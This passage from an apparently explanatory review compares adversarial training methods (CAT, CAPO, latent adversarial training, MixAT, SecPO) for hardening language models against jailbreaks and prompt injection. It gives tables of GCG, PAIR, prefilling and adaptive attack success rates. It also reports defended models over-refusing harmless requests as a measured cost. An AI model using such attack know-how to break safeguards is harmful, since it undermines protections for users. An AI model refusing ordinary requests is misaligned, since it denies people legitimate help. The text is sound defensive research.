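With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when the difference between the two logarithms is 2. The trained model's odds of giving the safe reply over the harmful one under attack are then *e*² (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. A larger difference raises the loss again, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

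The table shows percentages before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model writes and refines the prompts.

| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 |
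| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |

MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points in these five cases. The attack success rates come from 40 harmful requests, so even a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAT for five epochs on most models, which they count as 780 updates, and CAPO for 20 epochs, or 360 updates. At the 3.2 seconds per update they measured, CAT takes about 42 minutes on one A100 and CAPO about 19. R2D2 takes 128 GPU-hours, roughly 180 times as much as CAT and 400 times as much as CAPO.

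The CAPO paper reports a 299-fold saving over R2D2, counted in forward and backward passes. This figure assumes that R2D2 made 2,000 updates with 32 harmful requests each. The *HarmBench* paper gives 500 updates with eight requests each, which would reduce the saving to about 19-fold. The saving is large either way, but its size is uncertain.

The gain in robustness depends on including an attack in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO-style training without one, GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 points. With a single attack step, they reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%, a larger fall than with ten steps, although benchmark scores dropped slightly more. They tested the one-step version only against GCG, and the run lasted 360 updates, far fewer than the CIFAR-10 runs in which one-step training collapsed.

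Most altered embeddings match no actual token, so it is unclear why training on them should help against real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under the GCG text attack, but their reported p-value implies that they compared only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. For a simplified transformer, it derives an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

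### Latent adversarial training

An attack can also change the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because deeper layers represent more abstract features than individual words. They attacked four layers spread through the network, along with the embeddings. If *h* stands for the activations, *r* for a harmful reply and *c* for a refusal, the attack minimises

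$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r\mid h+\delta) - \log\left(1-P(c\mid h+\delta)\right)$$

The model then trains on the same expression with *r* and *c* swapped. For Llama 3, a further term penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training uses the same requests and replies but no attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

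| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the fall in attack success under GCG and prefilling, so comparing with the original model exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. Under PAIR, refusal training alone did not improve on the original model, but training with attacks did.

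The attacks took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, and every run finished within 12 hours on one GPU. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The practical saving is evidently smaller than the pass counts suggest, probably because GCG can try many candidate prompts in parallel.

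The success rates also depend on which grader judges the replies. PAIR succeeded on 8.9% of requests to the original Llama 3 according to the grader that Sheshadri and colleagues used for their main results, but on 54.0% according to the *HarmBench* grader. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Several attacks on the same request

*MixAT* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds. AutoAttack combines its results for images the same way. The figures are percentages for Zephyr-7B. XSTest consists of safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

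| Training | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 70.0 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Latent, with penalty on changed predictions | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| Latent, with ordinary conversations | 52.5 | 45.0 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 97.5 | 74.0 |

With the earlier methods, at least one attack succeeded on more than half of the requests. R2D2 resisted GCG completely, but an attack that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded 65% of the time. The results for latent adversarial training may understate its robustness, because they come from a version retrained on Zephyr. On the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, the combined attacks succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 90% on the original model.

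MixAT trains models on rephrased harmful requests with an embedding attack added, and takes about as long as CAT. Adding GCG examples reduced the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, but took eight times as much compute. MixAT still makes models refuse harmless requests, especially Llama 3, whose XSTest score fell from 98% to 40%.

The tests are noisy. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that the PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of requests to their CAT version of Zephyr. For the R2D2 model, they reported 40% in the text and 60% in a table. *MixAT* reports 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking.

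Another replication also found a smaller benefit from CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 30% of requests to the released CAT version of Llama 2, close to the 32.5% for the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a fall from 42.5% to 5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to strengthen CAT and CAPO by giving more weight to the requests on which the attack does the most damage. On Llama 3, one version reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 6.25% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. A second version kept that share at 100% but reduced the success rate only to 4.5%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

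### Adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Three of the defences fine-tune the model on adversarial examples. Of these, Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email.

| Defence | Adaptive attack success |
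|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| StruQ | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. On a selected set of defences and tasks, human participants in a red-teaming competition together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks against the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack it uses. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all optimise attacks this way, and the study did not test them, so its attack success rates do not carry over directly. But those models also failed against unfamiliar attacks in the *MixAT* results, which shows the same limit. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*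 (2026) also describes the narrow range of behaviour in the training attacks as a fundamental weakness of latent methods.

Commercial models have similar problems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, but sustained adaptive attacks still reliably broke them. Tests on finished models cannot show how much of their resistance comes from adversarial training, or how long that training lasted. The training lengths and costs given here come from open models, which are much easier to study.

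### A single epoch against prompt injection

*SecPO* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6-27B to ignore injected instructions, using one epoch of adversarial training. For each training example, the method searches for an effective injection against the current version of the model, with 30 rounds and 240 trials in total. The training is therefore short in epochs but uses a lot of computation on each attack, the opposite of a hundred epochs of FGSM. Some attacks still succeed against the trained model, and the paper analyses them to guide future defences.

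The run on Llama also produces a dataset of optimised injections, which can be used to train other models without a new search. This saves most of the attack compute, but the other models then train on attacks optimised against Llama. That is closer to training on the fixed sets that Nasr and colleagues criticise, so each model trained this way needs its own adaptive tests.

### Model size and the attacker's compute

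Even if a short run works, an attacker can respond by searching for longer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a FAR.AI study by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), measures how well adversarial training holds up against such attackers, using models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of these models classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Success is easier to define for a classifier than for a chatbot.

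In one study, each round of adversarial training added 200 new GCG attacks to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 attacked and clean examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more compute overall because each round used more.

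To compare attack and defence, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a spam classifier. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If *s* were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute for adversarial training would make the attacker use only 41% more. At every size tested, *s* was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

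With the same amount of compute used for adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack, which shifts the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, but none of the models tested had reached that point. Size alone is not a reliable defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that larger models take more compute to attack but do not necessarily become more robust to the same degree.

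The protection also depends on where the attacker places the adversarial text. Howe and colleagues trained their models against text added at the end of a prompt. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the text came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted text at the beginning. Embedding and latent attacks take less compute than GCG, so using them in training might help the defender, but the study did not test this.
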